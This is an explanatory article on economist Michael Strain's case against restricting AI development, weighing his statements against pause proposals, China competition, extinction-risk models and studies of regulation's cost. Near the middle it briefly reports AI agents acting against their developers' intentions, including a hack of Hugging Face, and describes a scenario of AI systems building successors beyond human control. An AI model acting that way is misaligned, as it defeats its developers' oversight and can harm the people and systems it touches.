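# Michael R. Strain's Case Against Heavy-Handed AI Regulation

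## What has Michael Strain said about regulating AI?

Michael R. Strain is an American labor economist who directs Economic Policy Studies at the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a center-right think tank in Washington. He is also a professor of practice at Georgetown University and a contributing columnist for the Financial Times, according to his biography at the Aspen Economic Strategy Group. His scholarly articles cover labor markets, public finance, macroeconomics and social policy. He sat on the committee that wrote *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Work* for the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, which advise the US government. AEI's *Research Archive* lists the report under November 21, 2024. Committees of this kind write by consensus, so the report is weak evidence of Strain's own views. AEI takes no institutional positions on policy, and his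 views on AI are his own.

Since the spring of 2023, Strain has written about AI mostly in terms of jobs, wages and growth, with a sentence or a paragraph on regulation near the end. His position in those passages is that governments should not pause or slow the development of AI, should aim any rules at how people use it, and should focus on helping workers through the disruption. In April 2026 he added that the American states should not regulate AI.

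### The proposals he is read against

Strain has directly answered only one proposal for restricting AI development, the "pause letter" of March 2023. In this open letter, thousands of signatories, including Elon Musk and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, called on AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. They wanted to give regulators time to catch up, and they asked governments to impose a moratorium if the labs did not quickly agree to a pause.

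A licensing rule would have no end date and would require a company to get the government's permission before it built or released an AI system, much as a drug maker needs approval before it sells a medicine. According to another AEI scholar, some Trump administration officials pressed for a similar system in 2026, in which independent testers, supervised by the government, would verify that a model was safe before it reached the public. The officials were reacting in part to Anthropic's Mythos, a model the company had held back because it could find and exploit security flaws throughout the digital economy.

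The European Union already has a general AI law, the EU AI Act, which sorts AI systems by risk. It bans a few practices, attaches duties to systems it classes as high-risk, such as software that screens job applicants, and adds further duties for developers of the most capable general models. An amendment called the Digital Omnibus, in force since July 27, 2026, postponed the high-risk duties to December 2, 2027 for some systems and August 2, 2028 for others, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026).

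Precautionary regulation restricts a technology before anyone has shown that it causes harm, often by requiring developers to prove safety first. Licensing is the clearest example. The EU AI Act is partly precautionary, because many of its duties depend on what a system is for rather than how powerful it is. Under the opposite approach, light-touch regulation, governments rely on existing law, act against specific harms and write few rules for development itself. Strain clearly leans toward the light-touch approach, but it is harder to say how far he would take it.

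### His statements, 2023 to 2026

Strain replied to the pause letter within weeks in *Kill the Chatbots?*, a column for the commentary service Project Syndicate. It ran in Diplomatic Courier on April 16, 2023. He called the demands for a halt "misguided" and wrote that regulation "should focus on how AI is used, not whether it can continue to ..." He acknowledged that governments sometimes have good reason to stop a technology, but said this was not such a time. He expected the right form of regulation to become clearer as AI matured.

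That June, in Project Syndicate's *The Inflated Sum of AI Fears*, he argued mainly that the public had become far too pessimistic about AI. Near the end, he warned policymakers against complacency and called for more help for displaced workers than earlier waves of automation had brought. In the version published by Diplomatic Courier, he then wrote that governments should see that generative AI, which produces text and images, is, like other powerful technologies, "appropriately regulated, with an eye toward ensuring its development is not unduly stifled." This is his most favorable statement on regulating AI.

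On November 1, 2023, Strain submitted a statement to the AI Insight Forum, a series of meetings at which Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer and three colleagues heard from outside experts. In the statement, *AI Insights Forum* (2023), he repeated his line from April that the right response to economic disruption "is not to stop the clock." He also reused much of the June column, including the volcanoes and the James Madison quotation, but left out the sentence about appropriate regulation. Under the heading "Public policy," he offered principles about work and economic participation but proposed no rules for AI.

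*What the AI Pessimists Are Missing*, Strain's May 2024 column for Project Syndicate, also doesn't mention regulation. Strain argues that AI can often solve the problems it creates, and that companies will profit by making it do so. One of his examples, in the version The Edge Malaysia reprinted in June, is SynthID, a Google DeepMind tool that puts a hidden digital signature into AI-generated content so that software can recognize a fake.

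His longest treatment of the subject, a 19-page essay called *The Case for AI Optimism* (2024), appeared that summer in the quarterly National Affairs. He argued that fears about AI's economic effects are overblown and, according to the essay's abstract, called for policies that support technological progress, encourage people to work and keep a safety net under those whom AI displaces. In *Don't Slow the Clock*, a companion post for the conservative magazine National Review, he wrote that "policies to pause AI development should immediately be rejected as unrealistic." He also rejected higher taxes on capital and stronger bargaining power for workers where the purpose was to slow AI's adoption, along with antitrust cases meant to curb technology companies' political influence.

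Strain made his bluntest remark about regulating AI in *Generative AI's Disruption*, a September 15, 2024 episode of the podcast EconoFact Chats. The host, Michael Klein, asked what government should and should not do to help with the transition. Strain answered that for the "technology itself," "the right thing for the government to do is get out of the way." He named the Clinton administration's handling of the internet and e-commerce in the 1990s as the model, and he objected to officials "trying to micromanage the algorithms." He also said government should anticipate the disruption, encourage research and maintain a strong safety net.

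In February 2025 he wrote a short National Review post, *Todd Young's AI Playbook* (2025), recommending an essay by Senator Todd Young of Indiana, one of the senators who had convened the 2023 forum. Strain highlighted three of Young's proposals: full funding for the science programs in the CHIPS and Science Act, new digital trade agreements, and a high barrier against technologies from "countries of concern." He did not necessarily support all three. He wrote that he disagreed with some of Young's ideas without naming which, and AEI's list of his work from the previous autumn includes several pieces against industrial policy. He took no position on rules for AI in the post.

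In *How Much AI-Driven Productivity Growth Do We Want?* (Project Syndicate, March 26, 2026), Strain argued that the benefits of productivity growth of 5% or 6% a year would clearly outweigh the disruption, but he did not discuss regulation. The following month, The Wall Street Journal reported that the White House was lobbying against AI bills in at least six Republican-led states. Strain responded on April 27 in a National Review post, *Trump Is Correct: States Should Not Regulate AI*. He wrote that the White House "is absolutely doing the right thing" because a patchwork of state rules "could significantly slow AI's development and diffusion."

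Most of that post is a quotation from the executive order that President Trump signed in December 2025, which Strain wrote "stated the issue well." The order is an attempt at preemption, the use of federal power to override or block state law, and it works largely by pressure. According to The Regulatory Review's *President Trump Targets State AI Regulations* (2026), Trump created a task force to litigate, told federal agencies to review laws that restrict AI's growth, and authorized the government to withhold federal funds from states that do not comply.

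### "Appropriately regulated" and "get out of the way"

Strain wanted generative AI "appropriately regulated" in a column and told government to "get out of the way" in an interview. The two statements are fifteen months apart, and a reader who saw only one would get a quite different picture of him from a reader who saw only the other.

The distinction Strain drew in April 2023 between regulating the use of AI and regulating its development removes most of the conflict. His formula leaves room for a law that forbids employers to reject job applicants based solely on an AI system's output, because that law regulates use. He opposes requiring a company to get a permit before training a larger model, since that would regulate development. On this reading, the June 2023 sentence is about use and the September 2024 remark is about development. His wording in the interview supports this reading,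 since he limited the advice to the "technology itself" and complained of interference with its development. So does Klein's question, which was about a transition in the labor market. In his answer, Strain was separating the technology, which he wanted left alone, from the workers, whom he wanted government to help.

"Get out of the way" goes further than Strain's June 2023 column, which asked only that development not be *unduly* stifled and so accepted that regulation may hold it back somewhat and that someone must judge how much is too much. An offhand phrase in a podcast should count for less than a sentence in a published column, but Strain had written much the same thing that summer. *Don't Slow the Clock* gives as its first principle that society should not try to slow the pace of technological advance. It also says the world would be much worse off if past policymakers had tried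 to "hold back or shape" the technologies of the industrial and digital revolutions. Objecting even to shaping a technology leaves government less room than the 2023 column did. In 2023 Strain had written twice that the right response to disruption was not to stop the clock, and in the title of the 2024 post the phrase became "Don't Slow the Clock."

His later statements also fit less easily with the distinction between regulating AI's development and regulating its use. In the summer of 2024 he complained, among other things, that backers of higher capital taxes meant to slow AI's adoption. In April 2026 he objected to state laws because they could slow AI's development and its diffusion through firms and households. Adoption and diffusion both mean use, and nearly any rule about use will slow them a little, including the rule about job applicants above. His objection to whatever slows diffusion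 would therefore, if he applied it generally, rule out most of the regulation he had seemed to allow. He may not intend that, because his complaint in 2026 was about a patchwork of differing state laws, which a single national rule about use would not create.

The two lines are therefore compatible in principle. Strain has most likely held one view throughout, that the use of AI should be regulated but its development should not, while growing less willing to accept rules that cause any delay. An example would settle the matter, but he doesn't name a rule on the use of AI that he would support in any of these columns, posts and interviews. Without one, "appropriately regulated" could mean a substantial body of law or almost nothing.

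### What he has not addressed

Strain does not mention licensing or the EU AI Act by name in any of these pieces. It is fair to infer that he opposes licensing, since requiring a permit to build a model is a rule about whether development may go on. His view of the EU AI Act is harder to infer. Much of the law concerns particular uses of AI, which is where he said in 2023 that regulation belonged, but the rest concerns the developers of general models, whom he would presumably leave alone. He might well dislike the whole law for its cost, but he has not said so in these pieces. His latest known statement on regulation came three months before the July 2026 amendment that postponed the law's high-risk duties.

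Strain has also not directly addressed obligations that fall between a ban on development and a rule for users, such as requiring developers to publish their safety plans or report accidents. He came closest in his April 2026 post, where he sided with the White House in its fight against state AI bills. Some of those bills would have imposed "transparency requirements or safety guardrails" on model developers, according to the Journal report he quoted. But his stated reason was the burden of many different state regimes. That is an argument against a transparency law in Utah or Tennessee, but it doesn't show whether he would oppose the same law from Congress.

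In the passage Strain quoted from the executive order, Trump called for a "minimally burdensome national standard" that would protect children and copyrights and forbid conflicting state laws. Trump also attacked a Colorado law against "algorithmic discrimination," saying it may force AI models to produce false results. Strain praised the order's statement of the issue, which suggests that he accepts some kind of federal standard, but he did not tell National Review readers what it should contain or whether he shares the objection to Colorado's law.

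## Why does he oppose a pause, and how does he judge the dangers?

In *Kill the Chatbots?*, an April 2023 column in Diplomatic Courier, Strain spent one paragraph arguing against the pause letter. If the gravest fears about AI are right, he wrote, "a six-month pause would be of little help." If they are overblown, a pause could do lasting damage by undermining American competitiveness or "ceding the field to less responsible actors." He dismissed the idea of a government moratorium with "Good luck getting China to comply with that," and he saw little point in giving regulators time to catch up, since they are always catching up.

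The argument is a fairly strong reply to that letter. It is a weaker reason to reject slowdowns in general, because its first half depends on the pause lasting only six months and its second half on what China would do.

### Could a pause buy useful time?

Strain did not explain why a six-month pause would help so little. Presumably he meant that nobody would solve a problem grave enough to threaten civilization in half a year, and that the labs would then resume their work. That is plausible, but it is an objection to the length of the pause. Anyone who shares the fear and thinks six months is too short has a reason to ask for a longer pause, or for one that ends only when developers pass some safety test.

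By 2026 many people inside the industry were asking for something similar, which they called "pacing." Matt Sheehan and Sophie Zhuang (2026) report in *What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?* that over June and July, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman, executives at Anthropic and more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies said publicly that safety might require a deliberate slowdown. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay in September called "We Must Pace the Frontier." Avi Parrack (2026), in *Can the US slow AI R&D and keep its lead over China?*, defines pacing as running frontier research below its maximum speed, for example by capping the computing power that labs spend on it, while companies go on deploying the models they have. OpenAI's chief scientist wrote of slowing down "as needed to build confidence" in safety measures, according to the Center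 for American Progress, a center-left think tank. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic formally paused, the think tank notes, so their conduct doesn't show whether the idea works. Still, Strain's complaint about the six-month length doesn't apply to a slowdown whose length depends on results.

His dilemma also omits a middle case: the danger could be real, but another six months of testing and oversight would noticeably reduce it. Judging a pause would then require weighing that benefit against the drawbacks, a comparison Strain avoids by considering only two cases.

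### Would China race ahead?

The other half of the dilemma is the claim that China would not stop and that the United States would lose something important by stopping alone.

Strain supported the first claim with only the one-line joke. The National Institute for Public Policy (NIPP), a defense think tank, gives a fuller argument. NIPP (2026) contends that Beijing expects American companies to obey any agreed rules, because American courts enforce them, while the Chinese Communist Party can ensure that Chinese companies do not. It compares this to Germany's evasion of the Treaty of Versailles and to Soviet conduct under nuclear arms control. It adds that China knows it is behind in the most capable models and in the hardware to run them, and so gains whenever everyone else slows down.

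China's official response to Amodei seemed to support this. The Foreign Ministry called the essay "fearmongering," and the nationalist state newspaper Global Times called it a "Cold War script." But Amodei had tied the slowdown to tighter controls on chip exports to China and a crackdown on "distillation," in which developers train a model on the output of a stronger one. Sheehan and Zhuang found that the official attacks overwhelmingly concerned this treatment of China and barely discussed pacing itself. They also found that Chinese technologists and policy experts doubted Amodei's motives and whether the plan could work, but did not reject it outright. Some influential experts told them that they were increasingly worried about frontier risks and interested in pacing as a response. These private remarks do not commit the Chinese government, but they do show that its refusal is less certain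 than Strain assumed.

Hal Brands, a foreign-policy scholar and Strain's colleague at AEI, drew a different policy from the same rivalry. On September 16, 2026, four days after Amodei's essay, he published a commentary whose title states its conclusion, *The US Can Slow Down AI and Stay Ahead of China*. He adds that if the United States is thinking about pausing or pacing, it must also get serious about "ensuring reciprocal Chinese restraint." Both think China's behavior matters a great deal, but Strain treated it as a fixed fact that ruled out a moratorium, whereas Brands thinks American policy has to secure China's restraint.

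In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Peter Salib (2026) argues that China will never sign an agreement that keeps it permanently in second place, so Washington must be prepared to threaten "throttling" to secure a mutual deal. This strategy is demanding and could fail. Still, most people who want a pause want a mutual one. Even the campaign group Pause AI, cited in Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, asks mainly for an international treaty that China would also sign.

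If China did keep going during a pause, the harm to the United States would depend on the size of its lead, which analysts measure in two ways. One is the time gap between the best American and Chinese models. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* puts it at two or three months in 2026, down from an earlier estimate of 12 to 14 months. A six-month halt by the United States alone would last longer than that lead. If the earlier figure was right for the spring of 2023, the pause that Strain rejected would have used up about half of the lead at the time. By this measure, his warning about competitiveness has become more persuasive since he wrote it.

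The American lead is much larger on the other measure, computing power. Parrack estimates that the United States has about nine times China's AI computing power and argues that this advantage, worth several years, matters more than a few months in research. American companies also spend more. Alibaba plans to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft alone spent about $80 billion in 2025, according to Brookings, and the four largest American cloud companies plan to spend $650 billion in 2026. Parrack concludes that the country has enough of a lead to pace its research, though the analysis assumes the safety case for pacing and covers only national security. Astral Codex Ten estimates that narrower safety rules would reduce the American computing advantage by perhaps 1% or 2%.

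The two measures seem to conflict, since Chinese labs closed most of the gap in model quality while the United States was tightening its controls on chips. A large advantage in hardware evidently does not guarantee a long lead in models. Distillation may be part of the explanation, if Amodei is right about its importance. Chinese labs that learn from American models would slow down if those models stopped improving. The 2026 commentary *America First* goes further, claiming that only one country can produce a frontier model and asking whether the United States could therefore pace AI by itself.

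Strain was probably right that a complete, one-sided halt would be costly, and his argument would be stronger today. It is much weaker against a partial slowdown, or one that China joins.

### How fast is AI changing the economy?

To support his case against a pause, Strain wrote in April 2023 that people worried enough to want one were "likely overstating the speed with which [AI] will transform the economy." When he asked ChatGPT to list a few of his articles, it returned five plausible titles, none of which he had written. He argued that hospitals, law firms, newspapers and government agencies would never accept such errors. Lawyers had also told him that their firms would not risk putting confidential information into these tools. He expected AI companies to build secure versions for business, but he doubted that a system barred from learning from other firms' data would be as powerful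 as optimists hoped. He added that businesses generally take longer than people expect to find productive uses for a new technology.

This premise conflates what the models can do with how much they have changed the economy, though the two can move at different speeds.

AI models have advanced much since Strain's test. His column credited ChatGPT with drafting essays and debugging code. By 2026, Brookings was comparing American and Chinese models on "long-horizon agentic tasks," which are long tasks that a model does largely by itself. The heads of leading American labs were also calling for slower development by then.

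There is less evidence on the economy, but it is more favorable to Strain. *Transformative AI Faces an Untransformed Economy*, by James Pethokoukis (2026), another AEI scholar, describes a spring 2026 survey in which the Forecasting Research Institute questioned economists, AI experts, skilled forecasters and the public. About 80% of each group thought the world at the end of 2030 would look much like the world of 2026. These forecasts don't measure how many firms use AI today or how much it has changed their work.

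Strain's prediction about the economy may therefore prove more accurate than his impression of the technology. But it is a better answer to fears about jobs than to the pause letter's request that labs stop training more powerful systems, because a model can be dangerous before many firms have adopted it. Parrack reports that the industry's calls for pacing followed a series of incidents in which AI agents acted against their developers' intentions, including a hack of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models.

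The premise also weakens the other side of his dilemma. If businesses need years to absorb each new technology, they could spend a six-month pause learning to use the models they already have, and the economy would lose little. Strain could answer that the damage would come later, once foreign rivals had built equally advanced models. But that answer relies on the argument about China rather than on the benefits of AI to American firms and households.

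### "A tiny one, I suppose"

In an April 2023 column in Diplomatic Courier, Strain called the chance that AI would destroy humanity "a tiny one, I suppose," and added that generative AI would hardly be the first technology to carry such a risk. He gave no number and did not explain his reasoning for calling the chance tiny.

In June, in his second column in Diplomatic Courier, Strain argued that AI looks more likely to save humanity than to destroy it. Scientists were already using it to develop drugs, including COVID-19 vaccines, and a drug designed with AI might stop a future, deadlier pandemic. AI could also improve our understanding of volcanoes, which have caused mass extinctions, and help detect and destroy an asteroid heading for Earth. He found these hopes more plausible than the idea that AI could "somehow use our nuclear weapons against us." In his November statement to the Senate,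 he made the claim without hedging: "AI is more likely to save humanity than to wipe it out."

Strain bases this view on his reading of history. In 1800, 43% of children died before the age of five; by 2017 the figure was 4%, and he credits technology with much of the difference. That record is a good reason to expect large benefits from AI, but it is poor evidence about the risk of extinction, because only a species that had survived could have compiled it.

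Strain's examples of asteroids and volcanoes support his argument less than he supposes. Humans have survived about 3,000 centuries of eruptions and impacts, so the chance that one of them wipes us out in the next century must be very small. Removing that risk would justify accepting only a very small risk from AI, and the one Strain calls "tiny" could easily be larger. Pandemics are a stronger example because they kill often and medicine demonstrably stops some of them. People in the industry today worry less about his nuclear scenario than about what Parrack describes as a loop in which AI systems help build more capable successors until progress outruns anyone's ability to keep control.

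In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023), a Stanford economist who studies growth, models how small the risk would have to be for a policy like Strain's to make sense. He imagines an AI that raises consumption by 10% a year but carries a 1% chance each year of killing everyone. Society must choose how long to run it. Each further year brings more consumption but risks everything people already enjoy, so the choice depends on how much they value a year of life. Jones starts from a typical American estimate of $250,000, about six times what an average American consumes in a year.

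In the model, people should run the AI until the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption, equals the growth rate divided by the annual risk. With 10% growth and a 1% annual risk, that ratio is 10. A year of life is worth 6 years of consumption at the start and becomes more valuable as people get richer, so they should stop when its value reaches 10.

How soon that happens depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which is measured by a number called gamma. When gamma is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to well-being, so the value of life rises only with the logarithm of consumption. For the value of life to rise from 6 to 10, the logarithm must rise by 4, which means consumption must grow about 55-fold. That takes 40 years at 10% a year. In Jones's model, it is optimal to accept the roughly one-in-three chance of extinction over those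 40 years.

When gamma is 2, well-being has an upper limit, however much people consume. The value of life is then 7 times consumption minus 1, with today's consumption set at 1. It reaches 10 when consumption is 11/7, or 1.57. People should stop after four and a half years, when they are 57% richer and have accepted a 4% chance of extinction.

| Gamma | Years of running the AI | Consumption at the end (today = 1) | Total risk of extinction |
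|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 54.6 | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 | 2% |

If the annual risk is 2% instead of 1%, the growth rate divided by the risk is only 5. Life is already worth more than that, so society should never switch the AI on, whatever the value of gamma. If AI delivered 5% annual growth, the rate Strain welcomed in March 2026, instead of Jones's 10%, even a 1% annual risk would be too high.

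Strain's position holds up if the risk really is tiny. With 10% growth, a gamma of 2 and an annual risk of one in a thousand, the same formula recommends running the AI for about 27 years, for a total risk of under 3%. The conclusion therefore depends on the size of the risk, which the model cannot estimate. Jones says the 1% and 2% figures are made up, and Strain calls the risk "tiny" without giving a number.

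Jones's results do support Strain's medical argument. In a second version of the model, society faces a one-time risk when it adopts the AI. With 10% growth and a gamma of 2, it should accept a risk of up to 4.9%. If the AI also halves the death rate, so that people live 200 years on average instead of 100, the limit rises to 29%. Without the longer lives, even infinite consumption raises the limit only to 7.1%, because extra consumption matters less and less to people who are already rich, while extra years of life directly offset the risk of death. Strain would therefore do better to base his case on medicine than on growth.

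That result assumes that the human lifespan doubles, a far bigger gain than the drugs and vaccines Strain mentions. The model also treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population. Many people think extinction is much worse, as Jones acknowledges, and they would set the limits lower.

Jones also notes that it may be best to delay using AI while research can still make it safer. In *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'*, Tom Houlden extended the model to cover pauses. He reported in August 2025 that an error had affected the original results, and his corrected code shows that the best policy does include a pause in some cases. Whether a pause is worthwhile therefore depends on how dangerous AI is and how much safer the delay would make it, and Strain's dilemma does not settle either question.

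### Does AI supply its own defenses?

Strain also considers the dangers manageable because he thinks AI can often solve the problems it creates, as he argued in a 2024 column in The Edge Malaysia. His example of deepfakes, which are realistic but fabricated images and videos, dates from June 2023, when he predicted that the profit motive would keep authentication tools reliable. In the 2024 column, he extended the argument to students who cheat with chatbots, swarms of cheap drones, and cyberattacks.

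On cyberattacks, Strain discussed the "defender's dilemma," in which an attacker needs to succeed only once while a defense must work every time. He wrote that many experts believed AI would ease this problem, and he quoted Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, as saying that some of the company's tools were up to 70% better at detecting malicious scripts. Strain was more careful about weapons, where he thought it too early to say whether AI would make the world more dangerous.

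Anthropic held back its Mythos model because of its skill at finding and exploiting security flaws. A defender can use that skill to find a flaw first, but until someone writes and installs a fix, an attacker with a similar model can find and exploit the same flaw. Whether AI favors the defender therefore depends on how quickly people fix the flaws it finds, which Strain did not discuss.

Strain relies on the profit motive to reduce AI's dangers, and it works best where the victim can buy protection. A bank will pay for better security because it bears the loss. Much of the internet runs on free software, whose maintainers often have no customers to pay for repairs. A company that lowered the risk of human extinction would benefit everyone on Earth but collect almost nothing from them, so it has little financial reason to try.

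## Would restrictive rules slow innovation and growth, as he argues?

Strain's economic case against restrictive rules starts with wages. Strain (2023) told the senators that new technology lets people produce more in an hour, which makes them more valuable to employers. Firms compete harder to hire them and bid up their pay. Better-paid workers buy more, so businesses need more staff. He therefore expects AI to disrupt jobs without causing mass unemployment. Over the past fifty years, Americans adopted personal computers, the internet and smartphones, and the unemployment rate showed no upward trend.

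Small differences in growth add up. In his March 2026 column for Project Syndicate, Strain notes that productivity growth of 3% a year, the rate at the peak of the 1990s boom, doubles living standards in 24 years. At the 1.5% rate that followed the 2008 financial crisis, doubling takes 47 years, and at the 6% he would welcome from AI, it would take only 12. On this view, slowing the technology would leave people a few decades from now much poorer than they would otherwise be.

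Strain concluded in a 2024 National Review post that policymakers should treat most technological change as "exogenous," economists' term for something that comes from outside the system under study. In his view, science and innovators' imaginations will determine where technology goes, and governments should soften the disruption without slowing the technological change that produces the gains.

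"Exogenous" is an odd word for technological change here, because if technology developed regardless of policy, no pause or tax could slow it, and Strain would have nothing to oppose. He must mean that governments can affect the path of technology but should mostly act as if they couldn't. He makes an exception for policies that speed technology up, and in his 2024 interview he wanted government to encourage investment and research. Accepting those policies while rejecting ones that slow or redirect technology is coherent, but he has to defend that position with evidence about what such policies do.

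Productivity growth also raises wages less reliably than it might seem, as Strain's own historical examples show. In the March 2026 column, he writes that average British wages stagnated or fell for at least the last two decades of the 18th century, and that some economists think typical workers waited several decades more for industrialization to raise their living standards. He concedes that many people in the American Rust Belt would probably have preferred slower productivity growth. But he argues that the United States handled the digital revolution better than Britain handled industrialization, partly because it had a safety net and wider access to education. His case for speed therefore depends on how well government looks after the people the technology displaces.

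### What he would do for workers

Strain raised the possibility in Diplomatic Courier in April 2023 of larger earnings subsidies for people without college degrees, and of community college and training programs that teach workers to use AI. In 2024 he added a strong safety net for "those who truly need it." He rejected a universal basic income large enough to live on, and a large welfare state for the middle class, because he thinks both would discourage work.

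Brookings (2026) divides such proposals into "brakes," which slow automation, "steers," which influence how employers and workers use the technology, and "buffers," which strengthen the safety net. Strain supports buffers and opposes brakes, and he sees the capital taxes and stronger bargaining power he rejected in 2024 as brakes. He called antitrust action aimed at technology companies' political influence a threat to long-term prosperity.

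In objecting to capital taxes, Strain misses one of the main arguments for them. Daron Acemoglu, an MIT economist who shared the 2024 Nobel prize in economics, has argued that the US tax code already favors machines over workers. If that is right, a higher tax on capital would remove a distortion, and any slowdown in automation would only return it to the pace it would have had under an even-handed tax code. Strain may have a good reply, but in the 2024 post he simply dismisses such taxes as efforts to slow adoption.

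### How much do rules cost?

Strain does not estimate how much any rule would reduce growth. The size of the loss depends largely on whether the rule delays growth once or lowers it every year. Suppose AI raises productivity growth from 1.5% to 3%. A rule that postponed the increase by a year would leave output per worker about 1.5% lower than otherwise, and the gap would stay that size. A rule that kept growth half a percentage point lower every year would leave output per worker 11% lower after 24 years, and the gap would keep widening. His arithmetic about doubling times is a much stronger argument against the second kind of rule than against a short delay.

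Most of the gains also lie in the future. In *What the Federal Reserve Is Saying About the State of the AI Revolution*, Pethokoukis (2026) reports that a Fed paper found AI had so far played little role, if any, in the recent upturn in US productivity. He expects that to change. Until an AI boom can be measured, nobody can estimate how much of it a given rule would have prevented, so the evidence has to come from other kinds of regulation.

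Some of the best evidence on this question comes from France, where many labor regulations begin to apply at 50 employees. A firm just below that threshold has a reason not to innovate, because success might push it over. In *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation*, Philippe Aghion, Antonin Bergeaud and John Van Reenen (2023) found that the share of firms that innovate falls sharply just below the threshold, and that these firms also respond less to a rise in demand. They then fitted a growth model to the data and estimated that the rules reduce innovation across the economy by about 5.4%, a loss equivalent to 2.2% of consumption. The rules reduced incremental innovation but not radical innovation.

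This supports Strain's general claim, but the effect is moderate and carries over only partly to AI. The leading labs passed 50 employees long ago, and Strain hopes for more radical innovation than the incremental improvements that declined in France. The study is most relevant to AI laws that apply only above a certain size of company or model, since those could give a small developer a reason to stay small.

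Rebecca Janssen and three colleagues found a much larger effect in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022). They tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's Play store from 2016 to 2019. After the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, took effect in May 2018, about a third of the apps disappeared, and the number of new ones fell by half in the following quarters. Using a model of the market, they estimated that in the long run the law reduces both app use and the benefit consumers get from apps by about a third. They did not put a value on the privacy people gained. They also relied heavily on comparing the market before and after the law, so other changes in those years may account for some of the drop.

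Apps are a closer comparison to AI products than French labor law is, and a small AI company might well react to high compliance costs as small app developers did. But the GDPR mostly governs what companies do with personal data, so it is a rule about use, the kind Strain prefers. Such a rule can be very expensive even if it doesn't restrict development.

Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, cites a third result, from Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo, who found that patenting of medical implants fell by 35% after a potential extension of product liability law. This supports Strain's general worry about regulation, but it complicates the case for light-touch regulation, which relies heavily on existing law, including liability. It also suggests that companies may hold back while they wait to learn what the rules will be, so a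 government that puts off writing rules may still slow innovation.

The EU AI Act's high-risk duties cannot be tested in a comparable way yet, because they do not apply until December 2027 at the earliest. The three studies make it plausible that a badly designed AI law would noticeably reduce innovation. But they do not measure benefits, and a rule that reduced innovation by 5% could still be worth having if it prevented a serious enough harm.

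### Use, development and the Clinton precedent

Strain's preference for regulating use has a straightforward economic rationale, though he doesn't spell it out. The same model can draft a wedding toast or screen job applicants. A restriction on building the model raises the cost of both, while a rule about hiring affects only the second. The approach works less well when the danger lies in what the model can do, as with Mythos, which is skilled at breaking into software, because a criminal who gets hold of such a model will ignore the rules on use. In *Should We Regulate Frontier AI or the Sectors Using It?*, a post for AEI, Howell (2026) gives equal importance to managing the risks of frontier models and the risks in industries that apply AI. That puts more weight on the models than Strain's 2023 formula does.

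Strain takes his precedent from the 1990s. The Clinton administration said in its 1997 *Framework for Global Electronic Commerce* that the private sector should lead and governments should avoid undue restrictions on online business. American internet companies went on to dominate the world. But in 1998 Clinton also signed a law that limits how websites collect information from children under 13, and another that sets out when online services are liable for their users' copyright violations. Both laws concern use, so the precedent fits Strain's 2023 formula better than it fits "get out of the way." It is also a single case, and nobody can rerun the decade under stricter rules to see how much light regulation contributed to the companies' success.

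The internet grew out of a research network that the Defense Department paid for, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that policymakers should take technology as a given.

### When does it pay to wait?

Strain wrote in 2023 that once AI was further along, "it will become clearer how it should be regulated." Economists have since worked out when this claim about learning holds.

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) model an economy in which each sector can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may have disastrous uses, but each year without a disaster makes one less likely. If a disaster happens, some of the sectors that switched will be unable to switch back, and the damage will be greater the more capable the technology has become. A sector should therefore wait until the extra output from switching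 exceeds the expected loss from a disaster, which depends on the chance that one happens soon, the chance of being unable to switch back, and the size of the damage.

In their numerical example, the technology has a 20% initial chance of being disastrous. They doubled the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI experts, about 10%, to allow for lesser harms. A disaster, if there is one, takes 20 years to appear on average. Half of the sectors using the new technology cannot return to the old one, and the yearly damage is one to five times a sector's output. The two technologies start out equally productive, but the old one improves by 2% a year and the new one by either 2.6% or 3.8%. With these values, their formula gives the following dates for the best path of adoption.

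| Yearly improvement of the new technology | First sectors switch | Half have switched | All have switched |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.6% | Year 18 | Year 35 | Year 43 |
| 3.8% | Year 9 | Year 48 | Year 59 |

In this model, adoption of a faster-growing technology starts earlier, because the technology soon outperforms the old one, but takes longer to reach the riskiest sectors, where it could do more harm. Faster growth also makes the distant future more valuable, so a short delay matters relatively little and an irreversible disaster would do more harm. Strain reasons instead that the more growth AI promises, the worse it is to hold it back. In the model, he is wrong whenever the potential damage is large. If the damage would be smaller than the technology's output, faster growth does justify faster adoption, though gradual adoption can still be best.

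The long delays depend heavily on the assumed 20% initial chance of disaster. If that chance is 2%, the same formula has every sector switching after about 14 years for the slower technology and 23 for the faster one. The delays also depend on the assumption that AI starts out no better than what it replaces. If it were more than 25% better from the beginning, the safest sectors should switch at once even with a 20% risk. Acemoglu and Lensman advise caution about their conclusions and acknowledge that faster adoption can become optimal if regulation or something else prevents misuse.

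The economists argue for government action because a company that adopts AI keeps the extra output but bears only part of the damage, so it adopts too early. A tax that varies by sector would correct this, but a single tax for the whole economy generally would not, because the sectors that could do society the most harm may not be the ones with the most to lose themselves. As an alternative, they propose a "regulatory sandbox," in which safer sectors use AI freely while the government keeps it out of the most dangerous ones until a set date. These are all rules on use, and the economists cite the EU's sorting of AI systems by intended use as an example. The sandbox is compatible with Strain's 2023 column but not with his later objections to whatever slows adoption.

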